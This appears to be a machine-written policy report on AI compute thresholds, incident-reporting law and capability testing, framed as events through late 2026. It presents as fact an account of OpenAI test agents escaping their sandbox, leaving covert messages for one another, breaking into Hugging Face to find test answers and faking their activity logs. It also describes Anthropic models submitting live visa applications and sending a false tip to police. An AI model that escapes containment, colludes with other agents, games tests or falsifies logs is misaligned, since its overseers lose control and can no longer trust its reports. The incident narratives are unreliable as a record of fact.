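|---|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Also the writing of the text | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Also the teacher's training | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The EU's recital points to the second method, because it mentions synthetic data. California's definition mentions the original training run and later changes to the model, which suggests the first. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would count all the compute a project used to develop the final system, presumably including the compute used to train any teacher model the developer built for the purpose. New York's draft had a separate, lower threshold for distilled models, but legislators dropped it. CSIS sees some merit in dropping it, because a rule that names distillation would not cover the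 next technique for making small models powerful.

A developer can also raise a model's performance after pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can match the effect of using 5 to 20 times as much training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁶. Some of the gain comes from letting a model reason at length before it answers, which uses computation each time it answers a question. Users who pay for more of this computation can often get better answers from the same model, but none of the thresholds includes it.

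### The McCandlish disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some with far less. These included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capability. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家 (ITHome), reports his view that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up without much larger training runs as AI takes over more of the research. McCandlish added that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

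*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that the figure includes the stages after pre-training, which makes it comparable with California's definition. But McCandlish said "most" models and gave no figures for individual ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶. If he is right, Anthropic still counts as a large frontier developer and must publish a safety framework, but the duties for individual frontier models, such as transparency reports, would not cover its smaller models.

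If the threshold is meant to cover the most capable models, the disclosure is good evidence that it misses some of them. Anthropic had reasons not to disclose the figure, because competitors can learn from it and a lower threshold would bring more of Anthropic's own models under the rules. But the company also stood to gain from showing how efficiently it trains its models.

In March 2025, the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) reported that Anthropic had said Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger. Most of the 2026 models apparently improved without getting that much bigger.

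backslashN draws a wider conclusion. Many proposals for international agreements on AI would have inspectors watch the largest clusters of chips, and that works less well if a smaller, unmonitored cluster can train a frontier model. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, which may still be more than 10²⁶.

### How many models cross each line

Nobody outside the companies has a full count of the models above the compute thresholds, because most developers keep their training compute secret. In mid-2025, Epoch AI looked for every publicly disclosed model above 10²⁵ FLOP. It found 33, and 22 more that it could not rule out. Forecasters expected the numbers to grow quickly. The table compares the counts with two forecasts from spring 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*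 (2025). Ranges are in brackets.

| Date | Basis | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Epoch AI's list | 33 | 2, one of them speculative |
| May 2026 | CSIS, from Epoch AI's data | About 18 | 3 |
| End of 2026 | Forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| Start of 2027 | Epoch AI's forecast | – | About 30 (10–80) |
| End of 2028 | Forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

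CSIS probably arrived at the lower figure of 18 in May 2026 by counting only models with firmer estimates, since models already trained would not drop out of the total. The three it placed above 10²⁶ were xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. On that count, California's heavier duties would have applied to xAI and OpenAI but not to Google, Meta or Anthropic. The real number is probably higher, because companies know their own totals while CSIS relied on estimates.

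Three models is still far short of the forecasts of two dozen or more by the end of the year. Secrecy explains some of the gap. McCandlish's statement suggests that developers also trained fewer very large models than forecast, and that some found ways to improve their models with less compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports from late 2024 that larger pre-training runs were no longer producing worthwhile gains, and says many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing.

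California's more urgent problem in 2026 was that its threshold missed some of the best models, which a higher threshold would not fix. Epoch AI had forecast more than 200 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2030, and concluded that regulators would have to either cope with that many or raise the threshold.

Outside estimates are also too rough to settle close cases. When a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI infers compute from a model's scores on standard tests. When it checked this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, above the EU line, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, below it. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, below California's line. A year later, CSIS counted it among the three models above that line, although the model had not changed.

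### Whether the thresholds catch harmless models

Old models are the clearest candidates for false positives. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that Inflection-2, from the same year, used 10²⁵, which puts both at or above the EU threshold. Newer models that anyone can download perform far better, so somebody planning an attack would gain little from the older ones. Epoch AI's list also includes Metabrain, a model from the oil company Aramco, at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

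The list also includes three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3, though Epoch AI calls those estimates speculative. A video generator is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon or break into a computer network, the kinds of harm that US state laws address. The EU's code of practice also covers large-scale manipulation, which realistic fake video could contribute to. Whether a model is a false positive may therefore depend on the purpose of the law.

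Few models are known to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. By CSIS's estimate, one that exceeds it is GPT-4.5, which was a disappointment when it came out in February 2025. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 fall below the threshold, even though they pose more risk than GPT-4.5.

None of these false positives does much harm. An old model needs few new tests, its developer may withdraw it anyway, and the EU lets the developer argue for an exception.

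### Lowering the line to 10²⁵

Anthropic supported SB 53 and called its threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish considers the lower threshold reasonable. McCandlish also expects it to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

The proposal would probably add more models than companies. Most of the models between the two compute thresholds on Epoch AI's list come from firms such as Google, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic, which have far more than $500 million in revenue. Several of these firms may already have a model above 10²⁶, and those that do would file more reports, using staff who already write them. The revenue test would continue to protect start-ups.

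Two weaknesses remain. The lower threshold would go out of date like the higher one, perhaps within a few years. And because the proposal applies only to large developers, it would still not cover a small company that trained a very capable model using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A lower threshold could apply to all developers if the duty were light enough, such as a one-page notice. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) praise California's advisers for recognising that different AI policies need different criteria for whom they cover.

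In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Unlike training compute, this measure would catch an efficient model trained with little compute, because its loss would still be low. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but pointed out that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit based on loss alone would therefore miss the gains from that stage.

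### Regulating the company

A law could also apply to a developer regardless of the size of any one model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* suggests that policymakers consider regulating developers or "model families", because two models that differ only by a little fine-tuning often behave alike, so testing both may be redundant. A company-based rule could also cover research that doesn't belong to any single model. McCandlish's argument tends to support such a rule, since a company whose AI systems are speeding up its own research may be a concern before it starts its next large training run.

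SB 53 places its heavier duties on companies, but the law covers a company only if that company trains a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A Michigan bill, HB 4668, uses spending instead. It would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had spent more than $100 million on computing for its models in the previous 12 months. Outsiders might find this easier to verify than a secret count of operations, because accountants already audit company spending.

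The main objection to a spending test is that a small company can produce a dangerous model. The test would miss a group that cheaply copied a leading model's abilities by distillation. It could also catch a company that spends heavily on thousands of harmless models, such as ones that recommend films. A combined test would miss fewer small developers, because it would cover large developers automatically and others if a particular model crossed a threshold.

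### Definitions relative to the best models

A relative threshold changes as the technology advances. Regulators could, for example, cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest one so far. In Epoch AI's median projection, about 11 notable models would meet that threshold in 2030, compared with more than 200 above a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The regulator's workload would stay manageable without amendments to the law.

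A relative compute threshold, like a fixed one, can miss a more capable model that was trained with less compute. A threshold set at a tenth of Grok 3's estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It would cover a Claude model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP but not one trained with 3 × 10²⁵, even if the second were better. Developers also don't know how much compute their competitors have used, so they could not tell whether they were covered.

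A definition could instead compare a model's capabilities with those of other models, as the EU's AI Act already does. The Act targets models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, and training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that a model belongs to that group. But any relative definition eventually stops covering models that have not become safer. A model that could help somebody build a weapon in 2026 can still do so in 2029, when it may be far behind the frontier and much easier to obtain.

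California may try a relative trigger for companies. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill in December that would limit the share of computing power the five fastest-moving laboratories could devote to self-improving AI. A state office would adjust the limits every quarter. A rule for the top five always covers five companies, regardless of how many companies are dangerous.

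### California's annual review

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The first report is due by January 1, 2027. The department must take into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, and it must align with a federal definition as far as that is consistent with the purposes of the state law
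- the views of academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies
- how early a developer can tell whether the law will cover it, preferably before training starts
- how simple it is to determine whether the law covers a developer or model
- whether somebody other than the developer can verify the answer.

The last three criteria favour a number such as training compute over a test of capability, because a developer can run the test only once it has a model. They also weigh against a relative threshold, because a developer would need to know its competitors' secrets to apply it. The first criterion somewhat supports a lower threshold, since the EU already uses 10²⁵. None of the five covers how well a definition identifies dangerous models. The law separately says that the definition of a frontier model should apply to models at the frontier, but McCandlish's evidence suggests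 that it no longer reliably does.

The department accepted comments until June 1, 2026, around the time Anthropic began to argue for 10²⁵ and six months before McCandlish's disclosure. The department can't change the thresholds itself, so any change requires a new law. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust one of the definitions by regulation, but legislators replaced that power with the annual report. The Reason Foundation doubts that the department will always persuade the legislature. In the EU, the Commission can move faster because it can designate a single model without an amendment to the Act.

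*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists which companies to cover among the choices that will shape for years how California manages AI risks. Legislators will also have broader proposals to consider in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California.

The review will have to settle whether to raise or lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler gave reasons for both. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they reduce the compute needed to train capable models. Reasons to raise it would be experience showing that models just above the threshold are harmless, or a growing number of small developers crossing it. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports lowering it, at least for large companies, which can afford the paperwork.

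### Bills in Congress

A federal law could replace these state thresholds or set a minimum that states could exceed. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would override state AI laws it considers cumbersome. On November 19, Representative Lori Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal minimum and add a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy announced a separate bill, the SAFE AI Act, the same day.

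Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the prospects for federal legislation within a few months were grim but "far from zero". Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. If Congress does define a frontier model, California's department must take that definition into account in its next review.

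## Incident reports and capability tests for AI models

California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations determines which developers SB 53 covers, but those developers must report an event to the state only if it is a "critical safety incident". In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, and California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in. Capability tests are meant to work before any harm occurs, by measuring what a model could do. Developers have mostly written and run these tests themselves, but in June the US government began to intervene in individual releases.

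### What developers must report, and how fast

SB 53's text, which AGORA reproduces, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury"
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
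- a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. According to the California Legislature, the reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

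Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The San Francisco Public Press used the heading "Hacking of code: no harm, no need to report" to describe a change made to the bill before it passed.

| Law | Deadline for the first report | Main events covered |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Injury, catastrophic harm and dangerous deception |
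| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Similar to California's |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law |

The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents without "undue delay". A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. The five-day category fits the Hugging Face intrusion better than anything in SB 53. OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara.

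### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. To measure their full ability, it had relaxed the safeguards it applies to public models and relied on keeping the test models off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models, without being told to by any person, got around this restriction, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test.

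Many copies of the models, called agents, were working on separate tasks and should not have been in contact, but they worked out how to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents found the messages and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message channel, and some forbidden internet access |
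| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and resumes testing |
| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it |
| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it connects them to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI went public a day after it made the connection, within New York's 72-hour deadline, so a shorter deadline would have changed nothing. The earlier delay matters more, because a duty to report the signs that staff saw in late May within 15 days would have required a report by mid-June, about four weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

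That assumes somebody at OpenAI understood what the signs meant. The company says the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know the message channel existed. A deadline that starts when a developer "discovers" an incident therefore needs a rule about whose knowledge counts. Without one, a company may have more time to report if its teams don't talk to each other.

### Which part of SB 53 failed

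At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a report, but he did not say which threshold. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan then listed several requirements, including compute, spending, 50 deaths or injuries and $1 billion in damage (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Her list makes the law sound even narrower than it is. One injury is enough if a developer loses control of a model, and the duty to report incidents does not depend on a developer's revenue or spending.

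There are three main suspects: the compute threshold, the requirement that somebody be hurt, and the fact that OpenAI had not released the model.

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic blamed SB 53's compute threshold. OpenAI says an internal research model "comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol" carried out most of the intrusion, but it has not disclosed the training compute for either model. If the research model was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, McCandlish is right that SB 53 did not cover it. But the law probably would not have required a report about a larger model either, because nobody was hurt.

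SB 53's definition of an incident does not require the developer to have released the model. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. However, one of the law's findings describes incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts", so legislators seem to have been thinking mainly of released models.

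The table shows how the answer changes if California amends one part of the law at a time.

| Change to SB 53 | Would OpenAI have had to report? |
|---|---|
| Lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ | Probably not, because nobody was hurt |
| State explicitly that incidents with unreleased models count | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Remove "causing death or bodily injury" from the loss-of-control clause | Yes, if the model exceeded 10²⁶ |
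| Remove those words and lower the threshold to 10²⁵ | Almost certainly |

The injury requirement was therefore the main failure, and the compute threshold may have been a second one.

The answers are "probably not" because of the clause on deception, the only one that doesn't require harm. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading is open to challenge because the exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. An outside investigation found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, and the unauthorised messages began during training, before the test.

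A report would still have been required only if the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". The party that would have to file the report makes the first judgment about whether that standard is met, as with "reasonably anticipated" in pathogen research.

The Office of Emergency Services defended the law's narrow scope, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible for ordinary hacking, since a stolen password at OpenAI is no more alarming than one at a bank, but it is a weak reason to leave out a case in which the AI company's own model carried out the intrusion.

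State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. It defined incidents more broadly, including some cases of a model acting on its own without causing harm. But it also applied only to models above 10²⁶ operations, so Wiener's claim depends on the same undisclosed number.

### OpenAI's request and its rivals

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that OpenAI defined serious incidents as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information.

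A company that has to report only what it discovers has less reason to look, and the monitoring duty addresses this. The same problem arises with carmakers whose cars send back no crash data. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases it might otherwise have missed, in which its models had entered real organisations' systems.

The proposed definition closely fits the last incident but may miss the next one, because it requires a threat to another company's confidential information. The word "could" in the definition might cover some near misses, but the definition would still exclude a model that took over only its developer's own systems, even if that was a warning of more serious incidents.

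Some people suspect that OpenAI wants to burden its rivals. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports one expert's view that the request could protect the company's lead, because large companies can absorb the cost of new safeguards more easily than small ones. OpenAI says its own safeguards have taken "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research.

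The suspicion is reasonable, but it applies more to some parts of the request than others. Filing a report costs little, and few developers have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Monitoring every training run and meeting stricter security standards would cost far more, and more developers would bear that cost if California also lowered the compute threshold. Legislators could require every covered developer to file reports but only the large ones to monitor continuously.

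### California's recommendations

In September, Governor Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws. The state's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols. The Government Operations Agency published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. Its expert advisers included Gillian Hadfield, who has argued for registering frontier models.

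The Governor of California blames the recent incidents on weak oversight in general rather than on one clause of SB 53. By the state's count there had been dozens of cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The report's main recommendations are:

- the state should set baseline safety standards, instead of leaving them to companies
- independent bodies should test models throughout training, development and deployment
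- developers should report more kinds of incident
- developers should have verified plans for containing and shutting down a model, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- the state should have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Together these recommendations would change SB 53 from a disclosure law into one that controls what developers may do. Wider incident reporting is the most relevant to the Hugging Face case, and it could work without the others. It would still need a new definition, and the wording will matter as much as it did in 2025.

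The recommendation for baseline standards applies to "all AI companies". Taken literally, it would drop the compute and revenue thresholds and cover thousands of firms whose models pose no catastrophic risk. A duty that broad would be worthwhile only if it placed a very small burden on each firm.

Some of the necessary laws are already in place. In September Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The remaining measures need new legislation, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

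### Reports of near misses

Federal agencies have already written a definition that doesn't depend on injury. In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the guidance centers on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

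The Hugging Face intrusion would qualify easily, and the activity in May might too. The guidance also defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

An event does not count as a control incident if its main cause was an outsider directing the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. The two problems need different remedies, but they can be hard to tell apart when an agent has read thousands of pages. GovAI recommends better ways to trace an agent's actions, and rules on which data developers must keep, both of which would make the cause easier to establish.

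Two of Anthropic's cases show how wide the definition could be. In May and August, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice form instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. In July, another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months.

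A deadline of 15 days from discovery would have done little to shorten that delay, because most of it came before Anthropic noticed the tip. Regulators could measure how long developers take to detect incidents and require them to explain long delays. Penalising slow detection would be riskier, since a developer could avoid the penalty by never finding the incident.

Near-miss reporting is a common recommendation. GovAI would make it mandatory and include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also includes events that could have caused harm but did not. NHTSA rejected near-miss reporting for automated vehicles because of the burden, but the number of reports depends heavily on how a near miss is defined. Anthropic's three intrusions were one for every 47,000 logs it searched, so a duty to report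 only entry into outside systems might produce few reports, while a duty to report every action that nobody had instructed could produce far more.

Getting developers to report candidly is harder, because a full report explains what engineers knew and which safeguards failed, and a prosecutor or a company suing the developer could use it as evidence. GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours, which give a developer some legal protection for reporting early and honestly. This protection should probably not cover the underlying harm, because a developer could then limit its liability for a serious attack by reporting it.

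The outside investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion was limited in ways a voluntary system allows. OpenAI gave two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, access to records for the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although its staff had noticed odd behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. GovAI proposes requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

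Even a broad reporting duty on developers would miss some AI incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that models anyone can download could power a self-spreading computer worm. A developer can't monitor a model running on somebody else's computer, so reports would have to come from victims, security researchers and the companies that run agents.

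### Criteria for an international response

Some incidents may need governments in several countries to act together. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado propose eight criteria for identifying them, and their team tested the criteria against real incidents. The table applies the criteria to the Hugging Face intrusion and the false police tip.

| Question | Hugging Face intrusion | False police tip |
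|---|---|---|
| Did AI help to cause it? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it within scope, for example not military? | Yes | Yes |
| Did it involve help with mass-casualty weapons, stolen model weights or loss of developer control? | Yes, so escalate at once | Depends on what "loss of control" means |
| Does it belong to a wider pattern? | – | Possibly |
| Was the harm severe? | – | No |
| Do countries need to cooperate to contain it? | – | No |
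| Was there irreversible harm that reached other countries? | – | No |
| Was it a near miss that other developers should know about? | – | Probably, so send an alert |

The criteria work well for the Hugging Face case because they call for escalation after a loss of control, even if nobody has confirmed harm. A government using SB 53's definition would have waited for an injury. But the police tip shows that "loss of control" is hard to define. If it includes any action nobody instructed, a spam message to a police website could set off an international response. If it includes only cases in which the developer can no longer stop the model, the Hugging Face intrusion might not qualify either, since OpenAI shut the agents down once it understood what was happening.

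Gomez and Machado accept that definitions for loss-of-control risks are still underdeveloped. They also identify three ways in which existing laws can miss incidents:

- A law that waits for confirmed harm will be too late if the developer can see the danger but not its effects. A company may know that somebody has stolen a model without knowing what the thief does with it.
- A law that looks at one incident at a time can miss manipulation or psychological harm that becomes visible only across many cases.
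- Legal terms can be too hard to apply in a hurry. The EU's definition includes the "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", which an engineer could not easily assess on the day of an attack.

To solve the last problem, they propose agreeing on measurable proxies in advance. For loss of control, a proxy might be any unauthorised access to an outside system, which would cover the Hugging Face intrusion but not the police tip.

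### How developers' capability thresholds work

The leading developers have written their own capability thresholds, which generally work in four steps:

1. The company names a dangerous ability, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and describes the level that would call for stronger safeguards.
2. It tests each new model, often with safeguards relaxed, to find out the most the model can do.
3. Its staff decide whether the model has reached the level or soon will.
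4. If so, the company adds safeguards before it releases the model or, at the highest levels, before it continues development.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model is at "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and at "Critical" if it could open new ones. In cybersecurity, for example, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

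In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached its critical cyber threshold. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company paused some internal work on Astra until it could put stronger security controls in place. The threshold therefore led OpenAI to act before release and without an injury. But no California law required the pause, and OpenAI itself chose the test, judged the result and decided which work to stop.

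Developers can disagree with outsiders about what their own thresholds require. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that an OpenAI coding model had reached the High level for cybersecurity without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework seemed to require against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging research. OpenAI rejected this reading but admitted that its wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). SB 53 gives such disputes legal weight because it requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, though this also gives them a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

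Capability tests can understate a model's ability if it has too little time or the wrong tools, and overstate it if the model cheats. The Hugging Face intrusion took place during a capability test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Some agents stuck on such tasks broke into another company, so their scores on those tasks would have been a poor guide to how dangerous the agents were.

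The intrusion also shows that capability tests can be dangerous. To find the limits of what a model can do, the tester has to relax the safeguards that normally restrain it. A law that requires more testing should therefore also set standards for containing the models during the tests, whoever runs them.

### A threshold met on expectations

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research applies if the company either observes or expects a large enough acceleration. On November 10, 2026, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

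Five days earlier, after studying the company's internal data, METR published its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

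The two accounts are compatible. METR estimated an acceleration that had already happened, while Anthropic relied on one it expected. Progress on well-specified tasks can also outpace research as a whole, which includes choosing what to study and interpreting unclear results. The threshold covers both observed and expected acceleration, so Anthropic could act without first determining whether the acceleration had already happened.

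An expectation-based trigger can take effect before there is clear proof that AI is speeding up its own development. If it is, waiting for that proof could leave little time to respond. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast, so a company could avoid new duties by saying it expects slower progress.

METR's review offered a partial check, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up their AI research. That concern is plausible, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgment on the most important point. A government evaluator could see the same evidence without publishing it.

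### The federal interventions of June 2026

The US government has also started to assess individual models itself. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create any licensing requirement.

On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic was able to restore them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

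*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, calls the result a licensing system in practice. The argument is persuasive even though the order disclaims licensing, because a developer that has seen the government force a rival's models off the market has a strong reason to seek approval before release.

Case-by-case judgment lets the government order restrictions on a dangerous model that no fixed threshold covers, such as one trained with little compute by a company with little revenue. The government can also lift a restriction when it is no longer needed, as it did within three weeks for Anthropic.

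But outsiders can't tell how accurate these judgments are. The models' return on July 1 could mean that Anthropic had fixed a problem or that the order had been unnecessary. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, The Information reported. Without published criteria, developers can't plan for the next decision, and they may suspect that politics influences it.

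Federal policy on incidents is just as unsettled. Hoefer reports that in October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then assigned a Pentagon official to design the disclosure process, while the agencies' guidance remained voluntary.

### Who tests, when, and with what appeal

| Decision | Who judges | When | How somebody can challenge it |
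|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own capability threshold | The developer | During development or before release | California's attorney general can seek penalties if a large developer breaks its published framework |
| Federal interventions | Officials, on unpublished criteria | Before or after release | Few routes, because export-control law restricts court review |
| EU designation of a model as a systemic risk | The European Commission | Once the model qualifies or the Commission designates it | The developer can argue its case, ask for a reassessment or go to court |
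| California's proposed testing | Independent bodies, under state standards | Throughout training, development and deployment | Legislators would have to decide |

Developers can test earliest and know their models best, but they lose out if a bad result causes a delay. Outside testers have less to lose, though METR's two investigations suggest that much depends on the terms of their access. In one, OpenAI restricted the dates and questions, and in the other, Anthropic restricted what METR could publish. California's proposal would make independent testing mandatory, but testers would have some reason to be lenient if developers chose and paid them.

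Testing only before release is too late for the kind of harm that occurred in July, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model. Testing during training would come closer to catching such harm in time, but the tests would need to be repeated because results soon go out of date. OpenAI found that some unauthorised behaviour by its agents became more common during a training run. Regulators could set checkpoints in advance, for example after a given increase in compute or a large jump in test scores, so developers would not have to wait for permission at every stage.

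Developers should have stronger rights of appeal against decisions that can do them more harm. A developer needs little protection from having to file an unnecessary report, but one that has to withdraw its best models can lose customers within days. Yet the main US export-control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary court review of agency action. By contrast, when the Financial Stability Oversight Council designated MetLife for stricter supervision, the insurer could make the council defend its reasoning before a judge.

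Because an emergency shutdown can't wait for a hearing, California could let the order take effect immediately and hold the hearing soon after. The order would expire after a short period unless the state showed evidence that the danger remained. This would limit the harm from a false positive without slowing the response to a real emergency.

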